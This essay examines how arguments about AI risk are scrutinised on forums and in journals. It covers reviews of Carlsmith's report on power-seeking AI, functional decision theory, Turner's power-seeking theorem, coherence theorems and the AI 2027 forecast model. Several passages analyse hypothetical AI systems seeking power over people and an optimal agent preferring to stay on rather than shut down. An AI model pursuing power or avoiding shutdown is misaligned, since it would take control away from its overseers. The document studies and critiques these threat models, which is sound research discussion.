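In 2021 the researchers Shimi, Collman and Perret tried to write the detailed criticism that comment threads lacked. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they said they wanted a better idea of what peer review in alignment would look like. They published their reviews under their own names, and each review summarised a post, identified its assumptions and judged its relevance to the field.

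Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, about a research agenda by Abram Demski. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms from human feedback that is itself unreliable, and his main example was language, which people learn without a complete list of rules. The reviewers thought language was an awkward example of a task with an ideal standard, because correct usage differs between, say, journalists and novelists. They also thought the post had not shown that its requirements were necessary for safety, although Demski had argued in a later post that they were. A journal referee might well have raised the same points.

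The reviewers could also be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo had asked in a post what people could do with a trillion times more computing power than they had in 2020. The reviewers thought the post's relevance depended on somebody obtaining that much soon. In the comments on *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo replied that he had neither assumed this nor believed it. He was using a forecasting method that starts by estimating how much computing power advanced AI would need with the knowledge of 2020. If a trillion times more would almost certainly be enough, the true requirement is probably lower, and advanced AI may arrive sooner than people expect even if nobody ever has that much.

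Kokotajlo later acknowledged, in a passage reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, that he had relied on readers knowing the method and could have explained more. A confidential referee could have misread him in the same way, but only he and the editor would have known. One drawback of public reviewing is that people who fear a very visible bad review may stop posting unfinished ideas, and one forum user asked the reviewers to get authors' permission first for this reason.

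### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked for comments on a *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He divided the argument into six premises. The first was that by 2070 it would become feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals. Later premises were that some of these systems would seek power over people and that humanity would permanently lose control. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the six estimates to get a probability of about 5% that all the premises were true.

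Open Philanthropy then asked for commissioned reviews, which are signed assessments that an author or funder requests and publishes outside a journal. Carlsmith released ten of them in December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with some of his replies and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. He added two more in 2022 and 2023, and then reviews by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The reviewers included philosophers such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, as well as people who worked on AI risk. Two reviewers stayed anonymous, and Carlsmith wrote on LessWrong that an economist did not want their review made public in this format.

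Carlsmith's report received unusually wide attention compared with most mathematics papers, which get one technical referee. His reviewers disagreed widely, with risk estimates ranging from well below 1% to more than 77%.

Part of the spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Six premises at 80% each give an overall probability of 26%, but at 60% each they give less than 5%. A reviewer who finds even one premise very unlikely ends up with a very low overall probability.

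The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. He used three steps instead of six. He gave 85% to the technology arriving in time, 95% to alignment being hard enough to cause trouble, and 95% to catastrophe if both were true, which multiply to about 77%. Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings, so he thought people could fail at alignment even if it were not especially hard.

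Soares also objected to how the report divides up the problem, because someone who lists many steps towards disaster, and hesitates to call any of them nearly certain, will always get a low probability of disaster. He thought that survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. If it needs six things to go right and each has a probability of 80%, the same arithmetic gives humanity only a 26% chance of surviving. Another reviewer similarly complained that the report should have asked how people could reach a situation in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

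Neither way of dividing the problem is neutral, and nobody had the job of choosing between them. But readers could see from the reviews which premises were in dispute, which a single verdict of "accept" or "reject" would have hidden. Carlsmith (2022) reported in a note in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that his own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022. He gave no reason there, so the reviews may or may not have influenced him.

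Open Philanthropy also tried a contest, in which judges awarded prizes to essays about AI. One winning essay argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. A commenter on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, who had already published a rebuttal of that essay, said he stood by his rebuttal and could not see why the judges had rated the essay so highly. An outsider can infer from a prize, as from journal acceptance, that somebody was impressed, but may not learn whether the objections held up.

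### Who the readers are

The same people and organisations appear repeatedly in this history. Kokotajlo wrote one of the reviewed posts and also reviewed Carlsmith's report, and LessWrong users nominated Soares's review for the site's annual review. Ahmed and colleagues examined this community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe.

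The researchers traced the origins of three ideas: AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They then looked at how these ideas develop and spread through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups have merged into one community, where community building and knowledge production support each other. According to Princeton CITP's summary of a talk by Ahmed, this culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", and its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

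If Ahmed and colleagues are right, ten favourable comments on a forum may be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions, because the commenters may have learned the subject from the same posts and career advisers. But they did not study neighbouring communities in depth, such as researchers who work on the present-day harms of AI, so their paper cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. An account of how people came to believe a claim also does not show that the claim is false. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

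### Philosophy journals

Philosophy journals send papers to referees the author did not choose. The referees judge whether the argument is sound and original, and the author normally has to deal with their objections before the editors will publish. As in mathematics, other people see the finished paper but not the referees' reports.

The long-established journal *Philosophical Studies* has devoted an issue to AI safety. Philosophers are well placed to notice when a word changes its meaning between premises, since much of their work is about definitions. For example, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine in *What Is AI Safety?* the idea that a project belongs to AI safety whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this idea conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. But philosophers may know less about how developers train AI systems, so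 a paper could pass refereeing with an unrealistic premise.

Books get signed criticism after publication. Nyrup (2026), for example, reviewed Travis LaCroix's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* for the *BJPS Review of Books*. Readers can see the critic's name and reasons, but LaCroix has no obligation to answer, and the review came too late to change the book.

### Refereeing before the preprint

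Computer scientists mostly publish at conferences, and one of the largest, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), now has a track for AI alignment. Under the track's timetable for the 2026 conference, referees had six weeks before the first rejections. Authors whose papers passed that round had one week in October 2025 to respond to their reviews, and final decisions followed a month later.

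Also that month, arXiv, the website where most computer scientists post preprints, announced a change in *Attention Authors* (2025). Review articles and position papers in computer science must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results. According to The Decoder, volunteer moderators were struggling with a large number of both kinds of paper, many of them written with AI, and authors now have to supply proof of acceptance. 404 Media initially suggested that the rule covered all computer science papers still under review, but later corrected its story.

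The rule reverses the usual order of posting and review for many conceptual arguments about AI risk. Carlsmith put his report on arXiv under "Computers and Society", a computer science category. If moderators classed a similar report as a position paper today, its author would have to get it accepted by a journal or conference before posting it on arXiv. The author could still post it on a forum or a personal website, where it would reach many of the same readers but look less like research to everyone else.

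### The Alignment Journal

A group of researchers is setting up the Alignment Journal to combine the strengths of forums and refereeing. In their plans, the founders acknowledge that forums are fast and that a few papers there get deep scrutiny, but say that all but the most popular work often lacks thorough expert review. They have an interest in saying so, but their description matches what happens to most claimed proofs in mathematics.

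The journal plans to pay its reviewers. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, with extra money for good or fast work. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600, or $60 an hour if it took ten hours, which is about the usual time for a mathematics paper. The founders tried a simpler scheme on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, paying about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer follow-up questions. The deadlines may explain the promptness just as well as the money does.

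Reviewers and authors will argue in private, as at other journals. But if the journal accepts a paper, one of the reviewers will write a public "reviewer abstract" of up to about three paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The journal will also publish the reviewers' names by default. An author who cannot accept the abstract's wording can withdraw the paper. The founders had feared quarrels over these abstracts but saw very few at the trial conference. Woit had suggested something similar for PRIMS.

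In a September 2026 announcement, the Alignment Journal says it wants work whose importance does not depend on a particular AI model, including "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". It also asks for refutations of published results. Authors must post a preprint before submitting, but the editors make exceptions for types of paper that the relevant repository does not allow. Without this exception, arXiv's rule could leave a position paper unable to meet either arXiv's requirements or the journal's.

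Several of the journal's editors and advisers are prominent alignment researchers, and its first funding came from donors who support AI safety. To widen the pool of critics, the founders intend to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields and to invite at most one reviewer suggested by the author. The journal began by inviting selected papers, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October. It will not publish reviewer abstracts for rejected papers, so readers of a rejected preprint may never learn what was wrong with it unless a reviewer chooses to post their criticism.

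## What forum and journal scrutiny found in four AI safety arguments

Critics found serious faults in four well-known arguments from AI safety. One was in a paper that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed for a journal. The journal rejected it, and he posted an edited version of his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A team of forecasters quickly admitted that it had used a misleading graph, and a mathematician came to doubt that his own theorem was relevant. But people who disagree about what makes a choice rational have argued for years without getting much closer to agreement.

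### Functional decision theory

The rejected paper, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on LessWrong, and Soares, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report. It proposed a rule for how agents should choose when others can predict their choices. Such a rule matters to anyone designing AI agents because a computer program may interact with copies of itself or with people who have read its code.

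Under causal decision theory (CDT), the best-known existing rule, an agent chooses whatever would have the best consequences. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended each option. The two rules disagree in this case. A demon shows you two transparent boxes. The left one contains $1,000. The right one contains a million dollars if the demon predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. If you see the million, CDT recommends taking both boxes, because that gets you an extra $1,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the demon would probably have predicted this and left the right one empty.

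If the demon is right 99% of the time, people who always take one box receive $990,000 on average, while people who always take both receive $11,000 (99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,001,000). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that taking one box is therefore rational. Schwarz replies that anyone who already sees the million does better by taking both.

Schwarz called some of FDT's advice "insane", but he judged the paper separately from that opinion, writing that published arguments rarely convince him either. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. One commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* thought that even this result was exceptional for authors with no formal training in philosophy.

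Schwarz's most important complaint was that the paper doesn't explain how to work out what FDT recommends. FDT's recommendation in a given problem is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it recommends something else means supposing something impossible, like 2 + 2 = 5. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the right box would be empty but would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares had described this as an open problem, but FDT gives no definite advice until somebody solves it.

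Schwarz also found that the paper switched between two questions: what you would get if you took a certain box, and what you would get if FDT recommended taking it. If the box in front of you is empty, the answer to the first question is plainly "nothing". The paper also claimed that a theorem supporting CDT could easily be adapted to FDT, although FDT appears to violate that theorem's opening conditions. It did not mention two earlier theories that closely resemble FDT.

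Readers replied on Schwarz's blog and on LessWrong. Schwarz had given the example of a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people and demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. He wrote that FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably have left a refuser alone. In 2022 a commenter named James pointed out that this depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. If exposure would cost $100,000, someone who always pays loses about $1, while someone who always refuses loses $100,000 whenever the blackmailer picks them by mistake. Refusing is cheaper on average only if the blackmailer mistakenly picks fewer than about one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz agreed that FDT might sometimes recommend paying, but he said there would still be cases where the blackmailer is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and his objection needs only one such case.

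In September 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill posted a second critique, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, on LessWrong. He asks the reader to imagine two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she expected you to take Right, as her note explains. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends that you take Left and burn, because if FDT recommended Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left out the bomb. He thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the choice with the better outcome when you know for certain what each choice will bring.

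Demski, whose research agenda had been reviewed on a forum, answered that MacAskill was judging the choice too late. Before anyone looks in the boxes, a person who will choose Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, and a person who will choose Right is almost certain to lose $100. On those odds, Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compared MacAskill's objection to a gambler's complaint that a good bet was irrational because it happened to lose. But unlike a gambler who has already lost, the person looking at the bomb can still choose Right. The two sides disagree about whether that matters, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

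Some other exchanges clarified the theory. MacAskill described a predictor that relies only on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He objected that FDT would then recommend taking both. Several commenters agreed that it would but thought this was the right answer, because giving up the $1,000 would not change a person's nationality, which is all this predictor uses.

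MacAskill also asked when two physical processes run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and no minus sign whenever ours does. It runs a different algorithm if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same one if it means "positive". FDT's advice depends on whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, so it could depend on how somebody reads the symbols. One commenter replied that being able to translate between the two sets of symbols is enough.

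Demski made two concessions. He wrote that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining the "fair" problems on which FDT is supposed to do best. He also said the difficulty of supposing mathematical falsehoods would look damning if any rival theory could avoid it. He thought none could, because physics is mathematics, but he withdrew that argument after another reader challenged it.

MacAskill's critique wasn't independent of Schwarz's, since he linked to Schwarz's earlier report when he raised the problem of impossible suppositions. Both men also suggested ways to get FDT's attractive results without adopting it. Schwarz would give agents different desires. Suppose two identical prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences never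 does worse by staying silent, because the total is then 2 years instead of 10 if the other is silent, and 10 either way if the other confesses. MacAskill would separate the question of which act is right from that of what kind of person to be. It may be best to be someone who cooperates, even if cooperating is sometimes the wrong choice.

*The Journal of Philosophy* eventually published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presented FDT as a solution to problems with both leading theories. The abstract of a preprint had called those problems "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract has only "counterexamples". Another journal rejected a different paper on FDT. The two decisions do not contradict each other, since the papers were different, but an outsider who relied on journal acceptance could have formed either a good or a bad opinion of the theory.

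The argument continued in 2026. In June the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the case against the theory in a post also titled *Functional Decision Theory*. Users voted it down to −13 on LessWrong, and it scored 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum. A LessWrong reader repeated the claim that FDT wins on fair problems. In July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as an impasse in which neither side would give up its intuitions.

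### The power-seeking theorem

The second argument concerns a theorem whose proof critics mostly did not challenge. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to test the idea that AI systems would seek power whatever goals their developers gave them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper that year. Shah, who doubted that forum commenters were good at engaging with details, was a co-author.

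The theorem describes an agent moving between a finite number of situations. A reward function scores each situation, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward possible. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the host described Turner's work as analysing agents through the range of goals they can achieve. In this sense, an agent has more power when it can still reach many outcomes.

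Suppose a robot can shut down for good, or stay on and then settle in one of three rooms. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutting down gets the highest reward in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Staying on is therefore optimal for three quarters of the assignments. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct for this to happen, because staying on gives it access to more outcomes that might have the highest reward.

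The proof generalises this with symmetry. If shutting down is best under some assignment of rewards, swapping its reward with that of one of the rooms makes staying on best. Every assignment that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on, so staying on is optimal in at least half of all cases. In *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, Adam Shimi, who also worked on the reviews of forum posts, admired this way of turning a vague claim about "most goals" into a question about the symmetry of the environment.

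Another forum reader was less impressed, complaining that a June 2021 draft never described in simple terms which environments the theorem covered or explained why they mattered. Turner strongly disagreed with nearly every point, though he apologised at one stage for having discussed a much broader draft than the one the reader had seen. In their conclusion, Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power. The reader replied that the title could still give people that impression.

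Turner did not withdraw the theorem, but he later decided that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. An optimal policy is like a list of the best possible move in every chess position. Developers train a chess program by adjusting it until it plays well, and it can become very strong without matching that list. Turner now prefers a follow-up paper that relies less on optimal behaviour, because he thinks that, unlike the first paper, it might apply to realistic agents and the way developers train them.

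Thorstad, one of the philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, reached a similar conclusion about the theorem's relevance in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The paper raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and applies them to Turner's model and to an earlier one that Soares helped to develop. Thorstad concludes that the theorems do not show that agents with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity, as the argument for existential risk requires. The robot in the example keeps three rooms available, and much more argument is needed to show that an agent would take control away from people.

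The count is also weak evidence about probability, because developers do not choose reward functions at random. Someone who wants the robot to shut down can choose one of the six assignments that favour it. The theorem does show that an optimal agent can seek power without humanlike instincts, which some people think a machine would need. But that is a much weaker claim than the one many readers took from the title.

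### The missing coherence theorem

Another argument is that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. An agent that does this assigns each outcome a number reflecting how much it values that outcome, multiplies the number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Many people in AI safety have cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any other agent will sometimes pursue a strategy that is worse than one it could have used instead.

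In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. Thornley is a philosopher who has worked at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute and comments on LessWrong as EJT. He posted the argument on 20 February 2023 and wrote that people had been vague about which theorems they meant because they could not have named a suitable one.

The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that any agent whose preferences meet several conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. But it doesn't establish what happens to an agent that violates them. To get from this theorem to the claim about AI, one also has to show that an agent loses something by violating each condition.

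The disputed condition is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't rank two job offers, one in Oslo and one in Lima. If they were exactly indifferent, a $100 bonus for the Oslo job would make them prefer it. Often it wouldn't, and in those cases their preferences are incomplete.

This seems to leave them open to exploitation. They might trade the Oslo job with the bonus for the Lima job, since they don't prefer either, and then trade Lima for Oslo without the bonus for the same reason. They would end up worse off than they started. But they can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up Oslo with the bonus, they would refuse Oslo without it. This rule doesn't require them to rank Oslo against Lima, so they can avoid the loss without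 complete preferences.

Many replies were about the word "theorem". One critic called Thornley's title straightforwardly wrong, because the theorems he discusses exist and are about a kind of coherence. Another said Yudkowsky had used "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must have some orderly property. Under that definition, coherence theorems clearly exist. But somebody still has to say which behaviour counts as self-defeating and show that agents with incomplete preferences can't avoid it.

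A better objection was that completeness seems reasonable for powerful machines. A critic challenged Thornley to describe a realistic case where a highly intelligent and economically useful system would lack it. The absence of such a case would support the conclusion, but through a claim about how people build AI systems rather than through a theorem. The critic also thought the post had other errors, but was too busy to explain them and expected somebody else to write a detailed comment. Other defenders of coherence arguments have said that critics of these arguments concentrate on von Neumann and Morgenstern and ignore other results, such as Leonard Savage's theorem.

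An older objection was that the conclusion would be weak evidence of danger even if a theorem established it. Shah had argued that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. A robot that only twitches can be described as maximising expected utility if we give a value of 1 to every history of the universe where it twitches in exactly that way, and 0 to all others. Any behaviour, including harmless behaviour, can be described like this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed, arguing that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. Her claim is about pressure on a system over time, so it needs evidence about how AI systems develop as well as a theorem.

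Neither Thornley nor his main critics appear to have changed their minds. The exchange was still useful to outsiders, because anyone who cites a coherence theorem can now expect to be asked which one they mean.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A computer model supported the date by estimating when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The website had almost a million visitors within weeks.

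titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the model and its roughly 300 lines of code. titotal is a pseudonymous computational physicist who had planned to ignore the forecast until it spread so widely. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, and titotal published it on 19 June.

The model relies on the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In the version that titotal criticised most, each doubling then took 10% less time than the last. The forecasters gave this version a probability of about 40%.

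The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645 and so on. Call the total S:

S = 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same list without its first number:

0.9S = 4.05 + 3.645 + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.1S = 4.5, so S is 45 months. The horizon doubles infinitely many times in those 45 months and is infinite at the end. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, the formula gave a negative number plus an imaginary one.

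The 45-month limit does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and the other thought ten years. The table compares constant doubling times with shrinking ones, assuming a working month of 167 hours. Its last row starts from an absurdly low ability.

| Starting horizon | Target horizon | Doublings needed | Time if each takes 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
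|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

Choosing the harder target adds more than two years if the doublings are steady, and eight months if they get shorter. These figures are not the full model's forecasts, because it had other parts, including a further speed-up from AI systems helping with research. But when a Reddit user called mambo-12345 ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

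As titotal acknowledged, a formula that eventually gives an infinite value can still be a good approximation for a few years, and the model stopped using the curve once the horizon reached its target. The larger problem was that the forecasters gave little reason for choosing 10% and did not allow for uncertainty about it. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the limit would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. titotal also fitted two curves that matched METR's data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

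titotal found some simpler mistakes too. The forecasters had argued that progress was accelerating more than it seemed, because companies now release new models sooner after training them. This actually points the other way. Suppose two models come out 12 months apart, but the older one had been ready for seven months and the newer one for only one. The company finished them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. A graph that the team had shared as its prediction did not come from the model at all, and its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier when the code used 10%.

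Another part of the write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then found that a table in the write-up gave the chosen dates. titotal apologised for the word but still thought most readers would have been misled.

Lifland replied within a day, on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph was not representative, dropped the argument about release dates, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he defended the assumption that each doubling of task length would take less time than the last. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks was probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, since very long projects may not need many extra skills. titotal doubted this, because there are far more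 tutorials and examples for short tasks than for long ones. Lifland also considered the model the "least bad" one available. A commenter replied that a bad model can be worse than none if people treat it as rigorous.

It is hard to say how much the critique changed the forecast. Lifland had already released a new version with median dates of 2029 and 2030, which allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028 because of events since publication. Lifland first wrote that titotal's points would not significantly move the team's median, then edited his reply to say that they plausibly would. About six months later, the team gave a fuller answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, disagreeing with most of the criticisms but reporting one main correction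 to the model. In August 2026, Lifland was still discussing when time horizons become infinite, on AXRP's *50*.

Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before it came out, though some saw only parts of it. Another blogger had looked at the code before titotal did. In *The practical value of flawed models*, this blogger recalls that they distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to almost zero, but did not notice how strange it was. The number of reviewers was poor evidence that any of them had worked through the formula.

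### Different errors, different responses

The mistakes in *AI 2027* were the easiest to settle. Anyone could run the code and see that it did not produce the published graph, and Lifland could accept this without changing his mind about AI. But testing the code could not show whether the 10% figure was a sensible assumption, because the code applied it correctly. Even if a superhuman coder does arrive in 2027, that would not show that the model had given good reasons to expect one.

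The coherence argument is missing a step. The known theorems support its conclusion only if agents can be shown to need complete preferences, and the rule about rejected options makes that hard to show. As with Deolalikar's proof, a critic can identify the missing step without showing that the conclusion is false. But "advanced AI will maximise expected utility" is much less precise than "P ≠ NP", so defenders could respond by changing what they meant by a coherence theorem.

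Turner's theorem has no such gap. Checking the proof in Lean would not weaken Thorstad's criticism, which concerns what the theorem implies about real AI systems. Conference referees could not have settled that question by confirming the proof either. Readers had to ask what people were using the theorem to show, and Turner eventually agreed with them on the main point.

Functional decision theory (FDT) lacks a definition it needs, much as Deolalikar's proof left "parameters" undefined, and Demski accepted that the paper should have been clearer. But even a perfect definition would not end the dispute over the Bomb thought experiment. Schwarz and MacAskill judge a choice by what the agent can still get, while FDT's defenders judge it by how well people who choose that way do on average. These are different standards for what a decision theory should do, so referees and forum commenters cannot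 correct the disagreement as an error.

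## Whether the lessons from mathematics carry over to AI risk

Deolalikar's critics had a precise claim to test and agreed on what counts as an error. Many were capable readers with nothing to gain from the outcome. Nelson and Blum also settled the disputes over their proofs sooner by conceding. Arguments about AI risk seldom meet all of these conditions, so people disagree about whether such arguments need open criticism or refereeing, whether the choice matters much, and whether mathematics is a useful comparison.

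### Open criticism and the wisdom of crowds

Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, argue that public reviews by many readers would probably sort good papers from bad ones better than journals do. A journal usually asks one to three referees, and if it rejects the paper, the next journal starts again without their reports. Public reviews would accumulate, so each paper would have more reviews even if academics did no extra work.

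The argument relies on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question and are right more than half the time on average, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. If each person has a 51% chance of being right, a group of 100 reaches the wrong verdict about 38% of the time and ties another 8%, while a group of 100,000 almost never gets it wrong. More realistic numbers give a smaller benefit. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

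When one reader finds a fatal error in a proof, the others can check it for themselves, so it doesn't matter how many missed it. That is why votes did not decide the matter in 2010, and why open criticism can work better in mathematics than the theorem suggests. Defenders of forums make a similar point about AI. A commenter on *Publish or perish*, who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, wrote that experts discuss journal articles in private but blog posts in public, so readers see far more of the analysis.

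Arvan and colleagues give two examples of open discussion working well. In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, put a "theory of everything" online, and discussion on physics blogs and in further preprints led to a consensus that it was flawed. So authors without an academic post can sometimes get experts to read their work. The other example, Mochizuki's proof, fits less well because most of the doubts about it stayed private for years.

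The theorem also fails if readers copy one another. Suppose each reader would be right 60% of the time alone, but copies a prominent reader one time in five. When the prominent reader is wrong, each of the others is right only 48% of the time, so a bigger crowd is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Arvan and colleagues expect academics to be too argumentative for this to happen often. They also cite studies in which academics predicted whether experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, which reveal other people's opinions, did at least as well as private surveys. But people who judge an argument about AI risk may never find out whether they were right, as people who predict a replication soon do.

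Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, objects that a larger jury can make things worse when established researchers favour work that agrees with their own. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each researcher had a 40% chance of approving a good but revolutionary paper, a majority of three would approve it 35% of the time, but a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. Similarly, on a forum where most regulars already expect AI to be dangerous, a larger jury would be more likely to reject a good argument that it is safe.

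### Refereeing for people who cannot judge the argument

Officials and funders often have to act on arguments they cannot assess. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends peer review for this reason. It adds that nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review and that governments rely on it whenever they can. *The dance of the naked emperors* disputes the value of that precedent, because journals have only recently made review before publication universal and scientists used to publish in many other ways.

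Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, also wants effective altruists to use peer review more, and *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026) refers readers to him for the detailed case. Critics on a forum cannot stop a post from appearing or make its author revise it, and those who sign a harsh review may later need the author's help or the funder's money. An editor can choose specialists from outside the author's circle, keep their names secret and insist on changes. Forum readers can still catch errors. A commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that it wrongly described a paid review service as part of an academic publisher.

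*bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, grants that anonymous refereeing looks better than "pal review", in which friends approve one another's work, but argues that the real alternative to refereeing is criticism after publication. *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready* (2016), on another statistics blog, is more doubtful about that alternative. It warns that without journals, popularity would determine which authors get read. It also reports a deliberately simplified experiment in which accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after reviewers had looked at the solutions. The experiment is a good reason to have somebody check a claim, but it does not show that the check must come before publication.

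A journal needs capable reviewers with no stake in the result as much as a forum does. PRIMS had an editorial process, but Mochizuki's colleagues ran it. AI alignment instead has a shortage of relevant feedback. According to *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, reviewers at a big machine-learning conference will probably give useful comments, but not on the questions alignment researchers care about most. Work that appears only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum may get no deep feedback.

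A good referee can partly make up for the lack of agreed standards. Schwarz, for example, disliked the choices that functional decision theory recommends, but he did not base his verdict on the paper on that dislike. A journal's decision gives outsiders what the Alignment Journal calls "legible certification", which it says forums lack. But outsiders cannot tell from an acceptance alone whether the referees checked the inference, the empirical premises or both.

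### What a lack of objections is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much an outsider can learn when readers examine an argument and find nothing wrong. Suppose the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain a fatal error, each reader has a 20% chance of spotting such an error, and nobody objects to a sound argument.

If independent readers each miss the error in 80% of the flawed arguments they read, then out of 100 flawed arguments, 80 survive the first reader and 64 survive the second. If 100 sound arguments are read alongside them and all survive, an argument that passes both readers has a 61% chance (100/164) of being sound. After twelve readers, about seven flawed arguments are left, and the chance is 94%.

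The whole group may be unable to see some errors, perhaps because everyone learned the same assumption from the same posts. If 30% of fatal errors are of this kind, twelve readers who find no fatal error raise the probability that the argument has none only to 74%.

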